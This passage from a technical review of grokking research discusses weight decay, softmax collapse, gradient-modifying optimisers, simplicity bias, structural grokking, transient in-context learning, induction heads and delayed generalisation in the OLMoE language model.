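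The two experiments give different critical sizes. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that started from the finished general solution still had 70% with 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

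In every run compared on small datasets, the networks that started from the general solution also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. Gradient descent from random weights had therefore not reached the better solution by the end of training. A general solution can have a lower training loss even if the early gradient doesn't lead to it, so the quality of the final solution doesn't show that gradient descent points directly at it.

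### Why some networks grok without weight decay

The efficiency theory depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues saw grokking without it in their division run. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking without regularisation. Their runs were much shorter, which may explain part of the conflict, and two later studies help explain the rest.

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, repeated the division experiment without weight decay. The network fitted its training data by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, the weights of the last layer went through cycles that Thilak and colleagues called slingshots. In each cycle, the weights grew rapidly until the training loss spiked and the network misclassified some training examples, and then their norm levelled off. The network's internal features hardly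 changed while the last layer grew, but they changed quickly at the spike, and validation accuracy often jumped at the same point.

Slingshots appeared with Adam and similar optimisers but not with plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient plus a small constant, ε. When Thilak and colleagues increased ε, slingshots became rarer and grokking came later. At ε = 0.00001, neither had appeared after 500,000 steps. But a larger ε also shrinks every step once the gradients are tiny, which alone could stop learning, so this doesn't prove that slingshots cause grokking. Nanda and colleagues found grokking without slingshots.

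Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced many failures to grok to rounding errors. A classifier turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the right answer y the probability

e^(z_y) / (sum of e^(z_k) over all answers k).

Computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. When the computer adds up the terms for each answer to calculate probabilities, a wrong answer scoring 16 below the right one has a term e^(−16) times as large, which is just under that limit. If rounding removes the terms for all the wrong answers, the right answer gets a probability of exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. Training on that example then no longer raises the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

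Prieto and colleagues trained plain networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With larger training sets, the networks began to generalise but stopped when the collapse set in. The collapse came later in 64-bit arithmetic, where the gap between scores can first grow to about 36. When the training set was 40% of the addition table, the collapse came before test accuracy improved at all. They also switched off the part of the gradient that the collapse removes, from epoch 6,000 on, in a network that was generalising without trouble. The network stopped improving in much the same way.

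This makes the conflict between the two earlier results less puzzling. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of their table, where a network memorises easily and its scores can grow for a long time before it generalises, while Power and colleagues trained on 50%. Prieto and colleagues suggest, but did not demonstrate, that slingshots can also rescue a network from full collapse, which would explain why runs like the division run succeeded late. The two earlier experiments also differ in task and architecture, so how much each cause contributes remains uncertain.

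Prieto and colleagues showed that networks can grok without weight decay if the collapse is avoided. They replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores, and their networks grokked on modular addition, sparse parity and handwritten digits. The weight norm rose considerably, as in Kumar and colleagues' network. On modular addition, the output weights were again concentrated on a few frequencies, although they did not trace the full algorithm.

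These runs bear on the direction and progress claims because, without weight decay, any growth of the general solution has to come from the training loss. Nanda and colleagues' inference that weight decay drives the circuit's growth therefore can't hold for grokking in general. However, the new function changes the loss gradient, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary gradient would have produced the same growth at the same time.

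Changes to the loss or the input can have an equally large effect. Squared-error loss penalises scores that overshoot their target, so training doesn't push them to grow indefinitely. Shallow networks trained with this loss can grok without weight decay, though networks with more than one hidden layer did not in the same tests. Prieto and colleagues also encoded each number as 14 random bits instead of using the usual one input per number. This made the data harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together without weight decay.

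### Removing the delay by changing the gradient

Scores keep growing because a network that gets every training example right can still lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which leaves its answers unchanged. In many networks, scaling up the weights has this effect, and Prieto and colleagues found that the updates after memorisation mostly scaled up the weights. In the output layers, the cosine between the updates and the direction that scales up the weights reached 0.9, where 1 means perfect alignment.

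Their optimiser, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

∇⊥L = ∇L − (θ · ∇L / θ · θ) θ.

With ⊥Grad, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay and without memorising first. On addition, ⊥Grad also beat the best weight decay setting tested.

This is fairly direct evidence that the ordinary gradient contains a useful component, since ⊥Grad only removes part of the gradient. But it does not measure that component along the ordinary training path, because after the first few steps the two networks have different weights and so different gradients.

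Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, changed the speeds of different directions. The gradient of a layer is a matrix, which one can split into independent directions, each with a strength (its singular value). If one direction has a strength of 100 and another a strength of 1, gradient descent moves 100 times faster along the first. Their method keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to 1. They compared it with ordinary training and with Grokfast, an earlier method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient:

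| Task and target accuracy | Ordinary training | Grokfast | Equalised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97, plain network, 95% | 5,392 epochs | not compared | 116 epochs |
| Handwritten digits, 85% | 43,100 steps | 1,800 steps | 700 steps |
| Multiplication modulo 97, transformer, 95% | 55,780 steps | 910 steps | 1,170 steps |

Each step takes longer with the new method, so on addition it reduces the number of epochs 46-fold but the training time only 14-fold. On the transformer, the exact version also made training unstable.

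The speed-up suggests that much of what the network needs lies in directions where the ordinary gradient is weak. But the method also changes the path that training takes. On the modular tasks, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob found that the faster method and ordinary training ended in different regions of weight space. On sparse parity, the paths first separated, but ordinary training later turned towards the region where the faster method had grokked.

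*GrokAlign* (2025) acts on the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how strongly each output responds to each input. On handwritten digits with cross-entropy loss, it cut the steps needed to reach 85% test accuracy by a factor of 7.6 and the time by a factor of 6.3, averaged over ten random starts. Grokfast did not help in this set-up, although it had cut the steps 24-fold in Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob's digit experiment, so speed-ups from different set-ups are hard to compare. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) compared GrokAlign, Grokfast and ⊥Grad on four tasks, including modular addition and sparse parity, and found the largest gain with GrokAlign.

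The benefit is smaller where networks don't grok. Prieto and colleagues found that ⊥Grad raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, from 60.0% to 62.7%, but slightly lowered it on the larger ImageNet and in a small language model trained on Wikipedia text. Their replacement for softmax did clearly worse on ImageNet and in the language model.

Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, reported no noticeable rise in a network's accuracy per unit of energy when it groks. This result has little bearing on the present question. They describe ⊥Grad as adding large constants to the loss, which differs from Prieto and colleagues' projection. They also report using 100,000 pairs for a task with only 12,769 possible pairs. If they drew these at random, the 60,000 training pairs would cover about 99% of the table and leave almost no unseen sums for the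 test.

Their efficiency measure may also make grokking hard to see on a graph. It divides the average of training and test accuracy by all the energy used so far. In one set of runs, grokking occurred around epoch 9,750, within 44 epochs of the intervention. Total energy would have grown by about 0.5% over those epochs, so a jump in test accuracy from near zero to near one should almost double the efficiency. That rise would be easy to miss on a graph that begins thousands of times higher.

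### What decides which solution comes first

The order claim holds only for particular combinations of data, starting weights and optimiser. The same transformer trained on the same sums can memorise long before it generalises or do both at once, depending on whether its norm is free to grow. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) argues that the data and the architecture determine whether grokking is possible, because they determine whether weights that fit the training examples also suit the unseen ones. It argues that weight decay, learning rate and starting weights affect the path training takes but can't produce grokking alone. Liu and colleagues failed to find grokking with the full set of film reviews, which fits this view.

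Model size also affects grokking. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports that the range of model sizes that reliably grok narrows as the modulus grows. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no tested size showed a delay in every one of the ten random starts.

Some networks memorise and generalise at the same time. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained two-layer networks on half of a modular addition table and replaced 35% of the training labels with random ones. Without regularisation, the networks learned the wrong labels and still answered nearly all unseen sums correctly. The two abilities were largely in different neurons. Deleting neurons starting with those whose weights were least periodic destroyed the memory of the wrong labels but left test accuracy high. Starting with the most periodic neurons had the opposite effect.

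With enough weight decay, these networks first reached high accuracy on both training and test data. Then training accuracy suddenly fell to about 65%, because they had begun to give the true sums for the mislabelled examples. Training discarded the memorising solution here, whereas in ungrokking it discarded the general one. In both cases the network had already fitted its training data, and which solution it kept depended on how heavily weight decay penalised each one. A network that has found a general solution can therefore lose it during further training on different data.

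## Experiments on which solution is learned first

Test accuracy can distinguish memorising from generalising in modular addition, but it can't distinguish two solutions that both work on ordinary test data and differ only on unusual inputs. Researchers therefore build tasks in which several solutions fit the training data, add test inputs on which those solutions give different answers, and track the network's answers to those inputs during training. This tests the claim about which solution is learned first on all runs, including those that don't grok.

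### Simplicity bias

A classifier trained to tell water birds from land birds can rely on the background, since most photographs of water birds show water. It does well on similar photographs but fails on a water bird standing on land. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives this example to explain shortcut learning, in which a network uses an easy feature that happens to predict the label in the training data. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to favour simpler functions even when more complex ones fit the data equally well.

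*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) showed how strong the bias can be. In its training data, one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features at test time left the trained networks' score at a perfect 1.00, while scrambling only the simple feature reduced it to about 0.5, which is chance.

"Simple" has several meanings here, which *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes as inequivalent. Four of them matter for grokking:

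- **Low frequency.** The output changes slowly as the input changes. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises evidence that networks fit such slow variations early in training.
- **Low-order statistics.** The output depends on averages and on correlations between pairs of inputs, but not on patterns among three or more.
- **Few features.** The output depends on only a few directions in the input. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved that when a flat boundary can separate the classes, such a network relies mainly on the one direction that separates them, however many other features are available.
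- **Small weights.** The network needs only a small norm to compute the function, as in the circuit-efficiency account of grokking.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same function. The parity of ten bits has few features because it depends on only ten inputs, but it has a high frequency because its sign changes whenever one of them flips. It takes one line to describe, but Abbe and colleagues estimate that gradient descent is extremely slow to find it.

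The early evidence on the order of learning came from image classifiers. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that early in training, a much simpler network could account for nearly everything a deep classifier had learned, and that the classifier kept this simple part even while it overfitted. The paper measured complexity by the number of layers but acknowledged that the correct measure was unclear. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) instead measured complexity by the statistics of the data, and found that networks first use averages and pairwise correlations, then higher-order patterns.

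The later *Wormhole Dynamics* describes an argument that the bias toward simple solutions comes from the way weights translate into functions, because networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions. If so, the simplicity of early solutions partly reflects where training starts, and is weaker evidence about where the gradient points. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that the bias can also become extreme in the last stage of training, as the loss approaches zero.

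Marty and colleagues turned simplicity bias into a prediction about the amount of data. They treat learning as compression. A solution costs C bits to describe, plus D extra bits for each training example that it predicts imperfectly, so with N examples the total is

C + N·D.

Suppose a shortcut requires 1,000 bits plus 0.5 bits per example, and a better feature requires 5,000 bits plus 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut requires fewer total bits until N = 10,000, after which the better feature does.

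One experiment trained networks to sort coloured images of handwritten digits into small and large numbers. With more training data, the networks switched from relying on colour, which was only loosely tied to the answer, to relying on the digit's shape. In a second version, each image also carried one of many small watermarks that predicted the label within the training environments. More data then moved the networks away from shape and towards memorising watermarks. As a result, shape, the feature that still predicts the label in new environments, dominated only in a middle range of dataset sizes.

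The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, Marty and colleagues measured C by the number of examples a network needs to learn each feature separately, so "simple" here means "quickly learned", which makes it less surprising that simple features come first. The experiment still shows that learning speeds measured separately can predict which feature a network will use when several are available.

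### Word order and sentence structure

English turns many statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For "The dog will chase the cat that can swim", a rule that moves the first auxiliary and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary both give the right question. They give different questions for "The dog that can swim will chase the cat", where the first rule wrongly puts "can" at the front and the second correctly puts "will" there.

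In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on 100,000 examples in which both kinds of rule agree and tested them on 10,000 in which they don't. In a second task, the network had to choose the right form of a verb, which depends on the subject rather than the nearest noun. In a third, it had to close nested brackets in unfamiliar arrangements.

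Accuracy on new sentences like those in training levelled off early. Earlier researchers had stopped training at about that point and concluded that transformers don't learn the hierarchical rule. At the same point, Murty and colleagues' networks averaged less than 40% on the questions that distinguish the rules and less than 50% on the verbs. After the full 300,000 steps, the averages had risen to just under 90% on the questions and just under 80% on the verbs.

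Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. Unlike in grokking on modular addition, the networks could already handle unseen sentences of the familiar kind before the delay. They then replaced this solution with one that generalized more broadly. The experiment therefore supports the view that networks of suitable depth learn the narrower solution first. The researchers tried depths from two to ten layers. On both English tasks, most random initializations learned the broader solution at an intermediate depth, while the shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never did.

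The weight norm rose in all the networks, whether or not they generalised, so small weights don't explain the outcome. A better guide to generalisation was how closely a network's computation on a sentence could be approximated by one that follows a tree, combining words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Networks of the depth that generalised best also scored highest on this measure.

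The trees recovered from every network also grew closer to the correct grammar, even in networks that never learned to form questions correctly. This makes it harder to infer future behaviour from growing internal structure, because a network's information about sentence structure can become more accurate throughout training without ever controlling its answers.

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) saw a more gradual version of the same order in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*. They generated sequences from trees and could remove the correlations above any chosen level. Their transformers first used correlations between nearby symbols, then added more distant ones level by level, and ended up with a method close to the exact one for inferring the hidden parts of the tree.

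### Two-step inference

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on a task closer to reasoning. It learned single facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and some of the conclusions that follow from combining two facts, such as the year in which Barack's wife was born. It had to answer without writing out the intermediate step. The 40,000 single facts were artificial and covered 2,000 entities with 20 relations each.

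Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of the facts, which the network learned individually but never saw combined. They tested the network on new combinations of facts it had seen in other combinations, and on combinations of the facts set aside.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of the first test right. It took about 50 times as many steps to approach perfect accuracy on that test. It showed no success on the second test even after two million steps.

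Here, gradient descent took about 50 times as long to reach the general solution as to memorise the training set, although the general solution is clearly simpler to describe. The training set had 7.2 combined facts for each of the 38,000 facts used in combinations, about 274,000 in total. A network that memorises everything must store these and the 40,000 single facts, roughly 314,000 items. The general solution needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 items, which is about a quarter as many.

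The order also depends on the data. When Wang and colleagues raised the ratio of combined to single facts from 7.2 to 18, the network reached 96.7% on the first test before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not have this effect. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than its size, which revises the idea of a critical dataset size. This fits the efficiency account well, because a higher ratio mainly makes memorising less efficient.

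To see what changed during the delay, they replaced one internal state at a time with the corresponding state from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. The intermediate entity, Michelle in the example, was already readable in the fifth layer when the delay began, probably because the network also has to answer the one-step question about Barack's wife, which begins with the same words. At first, replacing that state hardly affected the final answer, but its influence grew throughout the delay as the upper layers learned to look up the second fact.

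This supports the progress claim, with the qualification that training on single facts had already produced the first half of the mechanism. The second half formed slowly while the network was already answering its training questions correctly.

The network failed the second test because of how its finished mechanism is laid out. The lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second, so the upper layers need their own copy of every fact they use. Training does not lead them to store a fact that never appears as a second step. When Wang and colleagues instead trained a network to compare two entities, for example by age, it grokked and also succeeded on the facts set aside. That network can look up both facts at once in the same lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each.

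In a harder version, the researchers withheld some entities' attributes and gave only comparisons with other entities. The network got 99.3% of the new comparisons right and had inferred most of the missing attributes. Grokking can thus produce a solution that generalizes widely, but how widely depends on whether the architecture lets the network reuse what it has stored.

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revisited the first task with a transformer that uses the same weights in every layer, so it doesn't need a second copy. This network did eventually combine the held-out facts. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 training steps, learned to produce the right intermediate entity over the next 200,000, and gave stable final answers only after a million. But when the researchers added training questions that used those facts as both first and second reasoning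 steps, the network answered through the same intermediate entities within 300,000 training steps. They infer that grokking connects facts with little coverage in the training data to an existing reasoning path, rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

They also produced a case in which accuracy rose late without the expected mechanism. When they added questions for the second step only, the test curve looked like grokking, but the right intermediate entity did not appear inside the network. Even networks with the expected mechanism, after further training on 2,000 new facts, could immediately use a new fact as the first step but not as the second. A network can therefore grok a two-step rule and still need more training before it can apply the rule to everything it knows.

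### A flexible strategy that fades

In-context learning is a network's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. It is more flexible than stored answers because it works for tasks absent from training. If longer training always led to more general mechanisms, a network that had developed this ability should keep using it as training continues.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan et al., 2023) found that in-context learning often appears during training and then disappears. The transformers saw eight labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could copy their label. Each character also had the same label throughout training, so a network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters.

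To tell the strategies apart, Singh and colleagues tested the network on sequences with newly chosen labels, which only in-context learning can solve, and on sequences with no matching character, which require stored labels. Accuracy on the first test rose and then declined, while accuracy on the second slowly increased. The training loss fell throughout. They describe this pattern as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking.

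The decline occurred at every network depth they tried, and also when they replaced the images with word representations from a language model. More characters and wider networks slowed it. Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed both the rise and the decline.

In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined a two-layer network trained on 12,800 characters, with two labelled examples per sequence. A hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning. The network had memorised which label belongs to which character, but it could use this knowledge only if the right label appeared somewhere in the input. Otherwise, it did little better than chance.

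Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, where induction heads copied a label from the input to the output. The switch between strategies took place in the first layer. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved much as before.

This sharing helps to explain why in-context learning appears at all. A new network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made little progress for a long time, but one given the finished second layer from the earlier run learned quickly. Singh and colleagues then took second layers from a network trained only on data that in-context learning cannot solve. Layers taken after between about 10 and 32 million training sequences also made in-context learning possible, but those from earlier or later in training didn't.

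This result is especially relevant to the direction claim because gradient descent built part of a flexible mechanism on data that did not reward the complete mechanism. It did so because another solution needed the same part. But the part was reusable only for a limited time, and networks that had fully formed the hybrid strategy never developed in-context learning when later trained on the ordinary data.

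Singh and colleagues reduced this interaction to a small model with four lists of numbers. Lists b and c stand for the shared second layer, and a and d for the two uses of the first layer. The loss is

(L₁ + μ) × L₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²,

where L₁ is the error of in-context learning, which uses a, b and c, and L₂ is the error of the hybrid strategy, which uses d, b and c. The list a has 20 numbers and d has 160, so a is quicker to learn. With μ = 0.1, perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of at least 0.1 × L₂, and the gradient continues to build d. As d grows, the last term pushes a back to zero. If μ is 0, in-context learning is as good as the hybrid, and the faster strategy stays.

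### When the general solution comes first

Transience reverses the order seen in grokking. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) explains the reversal as a trade-off between fit and complexity. In one of the paper's tasks, a transformer is given the colours of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. A memorising predictor identifies which training urn the balls came from, while a general one estimates any urn's mixture of colours from the draws. The memorising predictor fits the training data better but has to store every training urn's mixture.

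At intermediate numbers of urns, the transformers first behaved like the general predictor and later like the memorising one. The time until the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of urns. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks. After fitting three parameters, they could predict the transformers' outputs throughout training almost perfectly.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether the two solutions are separate. They studied tasks in which the context contains inputs and outputs of an unknown linear rule. In a simple case, every training task multiplies x by 1 or −1, and a new context fits y = 0.5x. The general solution infers the factor 0.5 from the context. The memorising solution has only the two training factors to use, so it uses 1, the nearer one.

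The two training factors have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, like factors drawn from a standard bell curve. The average and variance don't show that 0.5 never occurs in training, so a learner that has picked up only those two statistics answers roughly as the general solution would. It starts to favour 1 and −1 only when it learns higher-order statistics. In Turnbull and Simon's theory, the general solution is approximately the memorising solution with everything above the third degree left out.

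This order also appeared in networks whose features stay fixed during training. Errors on new tasks were lowest after roughly a million examples and were rising again beyond ten million. These networks cannot form new circuits, so a general solution can appear and fade without competition between circuits.

The transformer experiment is a stronger test, because transformers do learn features. Turnbull and Simon trained them on sets of 256 tasks with matching averages and variances but different fourth-order statistics. With ordinary tasks, the transformers generalised and then began to memorise. They memorised later when the fourth-order pattern was weaker, and when it was absent, they generalised throughout the run. This confirms and extends the earlier work on statistics of increasing complexity, though only for linear regression.

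If this pattern holds more widely, early gradients may point towards the general solution because it lies on the way to the memorising one. We could then infer little about where training will end from a positive gradient component towards the general solution, which would weaken a natural reading of the direction claim.

### What longer training favours

With longer training, Murty and colleagues' networks gained a more general rule, while Singh and colleagues' networks lost one. In both cases, training continued to reduce an objective measured on the training data. Training favours a more general mechanism only if that mechanism lowers the objective, for instance by fitting the training data more exactly or by achieving the same fit with smaller weights.

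The 2023 experiments on in-context learning support this. When Singh and colleagues added a penalty on the squared weights, in-context learning no longer faded within the period they tested, and the stored labels began to fade instead. They infer that in-context learning needs a smaller weight norm. Without the penalty, a smaller norm gave no advantage, and the network moved to the strategy with the lower loss. But when the penalty was too strong, in-context learning faded again.

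Changing the data had a similar effect. In the original task, the network had to match two different drawings of the same character, which made copying a label less reliable than recalling a stored one. In the 2025 follow-up, Singh and colleagues put an exact copy of the query image into the context. The stored labels were as useful as before, but in-context learning now persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

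Stopping training at a convenient point can therefore hide either a later gain or a later loss. The studies that Murty and colleagues corrected stopped too early to see the general rule. An earlier study of in-context learning stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability had peaked, so it missed the later decline. None of these experiments used a large language model. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the large vocabulary and very unequal word frequencies of natural language may delay the decline enough that nobody had yet seen it in models trained on natural language.

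## Evidence from training runs of language models

During pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Researchers have looked for grokking and phase changes in pretraining and in the reinforcement learning that often follows it.

### Why grokking does not carry over neatly

Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text about once, while networks that grok train on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. Because nearly every passage is new to a language model, its training loss already measures how well it predicts unseen text.

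Web text isn't a finite table of grammar or arithmetic examples, so researchers can't hold out some of its cells for testing. When they test a model on a sentence, they can't easily tell whether the training data included that sentence, a near copy, or only other examples of the same rule.

The small transformer that learned modular addition had far more weights than it needed, enough to hold both a lookup table and a rule. A language model, by contrast, always has more to learn, and weights that store one passage are not available for anything else. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, suggested that this shortage of weights may itself act as a form of regularisation.

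In 2022 Nanda thought grokking was "probably not" relevant to large models, because models such as GPT-3 trained on practically unlimited data and repeating data could harm them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still find no demonstration that the quantitative results on grokking hold in large-scale pretraining.

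Grokking also looks milder when researchers deliberately produce it on language. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on film reviews and found that the change was more gradual than in modular addition, which *Omnigrok* had also found. The 2024 paper suggests that language needs messier internal representations than arithmetic does.

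### Smooth loss curves and hidden phase changes

Nanda thought phase changes were more relevant to large models than grokking was. He conjectured that each circuit forms in its own phase change, and that a large model's smooth loss curve is the sum of many small phase changes. The main evidence came from toy tasks. When a small transformer was trained to add five-digit numbers, it learned each of the six digits of the answer in a separate phase change, and the total loss showed only small bumps. The order in which it learned the digits varied between runs.

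A short calculation shows how sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose the k-th most common skill affects a share of the text proportional to 1/k², and the model learns the skills in order of frequency, each one instantly. After n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to

1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + … ≈ 1/n.

Learning the 101st skill then lowers the remaining loss by only about 1%, even though the model's performance at that skill goes from nothing to perfect. Barez and colleagues describe a more developed theory of this kind, from Michaud and colleagues (2023).

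The total curve can't confirm the conjecture, because skills that improve gradually would also add up to a smooth curve. Finer measurements give it some support. According to Barez and colleagues, Chang and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on a million individual tokens through five pretraining runs and found sudden rises and falls that recurred at consistent points across runs. But in controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024), many attention heads developed gradually and together produced a sharp change in performance, so a jump in one skill doesn't prove that any single component formed suddenly.

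### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-studied general-purpose mechanism that researchers have watched form in language models. They continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Given the sequence A B C A B, they predict C. Olsson and colleagues (2022) examined them, and Barez and colleagues summarise the results.

It needs two attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones:

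1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, marks each position with the token just before it. The position of C thus carries the mark "after B".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, starts from the current token, the second B. It looks for an earlier position marked "after B", finds C and raises the score of C as the next token.

In an induction circuit, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a second head searches for those marks. Neither head helps predict repeated text without the other. In ordinary text, knowing the previous token can also help with other predictions, so the first head might form for that reason and be available later. Nanda tested this by training a small transformer on random tokens in which one stretch repeated. The circuit still formed, even though the previous token alone didn't help with prediction there.

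Nanda again preferred the lottery-ticket explanation, that weak versions of the parts exist from the start. A head that attends evenly to the ten preceding tokens gives a tenth of its attention to the previous token, which produces a weak form of the mark. The second head can then lower the loss slightly by using it, and each improvement in one head strengthens the gradient on the other, as in the equations of He and colleagues. For induction heads this remains a conjecture, because it is not based on measurements of the early gradients.

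Olsson and colleagues measured how much language models gain from extra context by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. The gain rose abruptly while induction heads were forming, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Before that, the models relied on token frequencies and gained nothing from an earlier occurrence of the same pattern. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

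Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each position received information about the previous token without a separate attention head. One-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never developed, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is better causal evidence than removing a head from a finished model, because it shows that supplying one part of the mechanism makes the whole mechanism form sooner.

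A new mechanism clearly formed in these runs, but this was a phase change without grokking, since the models hadn't first memorised the examples concerned. The mechanism works on almost any kind of text, so it is much more general than a rule for one table, but matching and copying is far simpler than planning. Induction heads may still be a step towards something broader. Barez and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) in which some induction heads later turn into function vector heads, which represent the task that a set of examples illustrates and eventually contribute most to learning from a few examples.

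Evidence that internal structure comes before behaviour is stronger for two other abilities. Barez and colleagues report both findings. In models that learn to fill in missing words, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that attention patterns that follow a sentence's grammar formed before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in factual knowledge. These findings support the progress claim outside arithmetic. They don't establish the direction claim, because a mechanism can form well before the behaviour it supports and still be absent from the first gradients.

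### Delayed gains in a 7-billion-parameter model

Li, Fan and Zhou (*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, 2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from its pretraining run. They compared the loss on 10,000 pieces of training text with scores on test questions in mathematics, code, commonsense and chemistry.

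Li and colleagues needed new definitions. They counted a text as memorised from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed below a threshold and close to its final value. The raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly, so they lightly fine-tuned each one before testing it.

Texts settled at different times, and test scores began to rise steadily only after many texts in the same subject had settled. Mathematics and code needed many more settled texts than the other two subjects. Li and colleagues then grouped the texts by when they settled and the questions by when the answers became reliably correct, and paired text groups with question groups of similar content. In what they call local grokking, the score in the four mathematics pairs they present rose after the loss had flattened, and the delay was longer for texts that settled later.

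"Memorised" has a much weaker meaning here than in modular addition. In the chemistry tests, Li and colleagues tried loss thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 2.0 per token means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, so its chance of reproducing ten such tokens in a row is about two in a billion. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the loss on a text can settle before the model has read it, because the model has learned from similar texts. Their method comes closer to measuring when a text stops becoming more predictable.

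The sudden rise in the paired curves is also partly due to how the questions were grouped. If a group consists of questions whose answers became reliable at the same checkpoint, its average score must jump at that checkpoint. The delay is more informative, but its length is uncertain because the groups settled at steps 125,000, 245,000, 490,000 and 615,000, which implies that checkpoints were about 120,000 steps apart.

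Li and colleagues' second finding concerns the inside of the model. OLMoE is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For each text, the researchers listed the experts that contributed most in each layer, then counted how many changes would turn one text's list into another's.

Early in pretraining, nearly all texts took the same route through the model's experts. The routes then diverged, but after the loss on a group of texts had settled, the routes of related texts became more alike again. They converged most in the early layers and moved further apart in the final layer. The routes for mathematics and code did not converge with each other, so the model wasn't simply using fewer experts for everything.

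This fits a limited form of the progress claim, because the computation kept changing while the loss on those texts stayed flat. It is weaker evidence of what the change achieved. The similarity of routes tracked test scores closely, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 in absolute value. But Li and colleagues calculated these from at most ten checkpoints, leaving out those before the scores began to rise. Any two quantities that change steadily over so few points will correlate strongly. The researchers did not alter the routes to see whether the scores changed, and a list of experts identifies where a computation happens, but not what it is. The result looks more like wider use of existing components than the formation of a new one, though it doesn't rule out new mechanisms forming within the experts.

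The paper's mathematical argument does not settle this either. It links simpler routing to better generalisation in a one-layer model, but assumes that the router is fixed and the experts stay close to their starting weights. Neither assumption holds during the pretraining run that the argument is meant to explain.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) makes two criticisms of Li and colleagues' work. Fine-tuning before each test makes it unclear how much of the pattern comes from pretraining, and Li and colleagues defined grokking by training loss alone, without a validation split. The second criticism is valid, but another of Li and colleagues' experiments partly answers the first. They trained a model with 55 million parameters and tested it without fine-tuning, and related texts again came to share more of their routes after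 the loss had settled.

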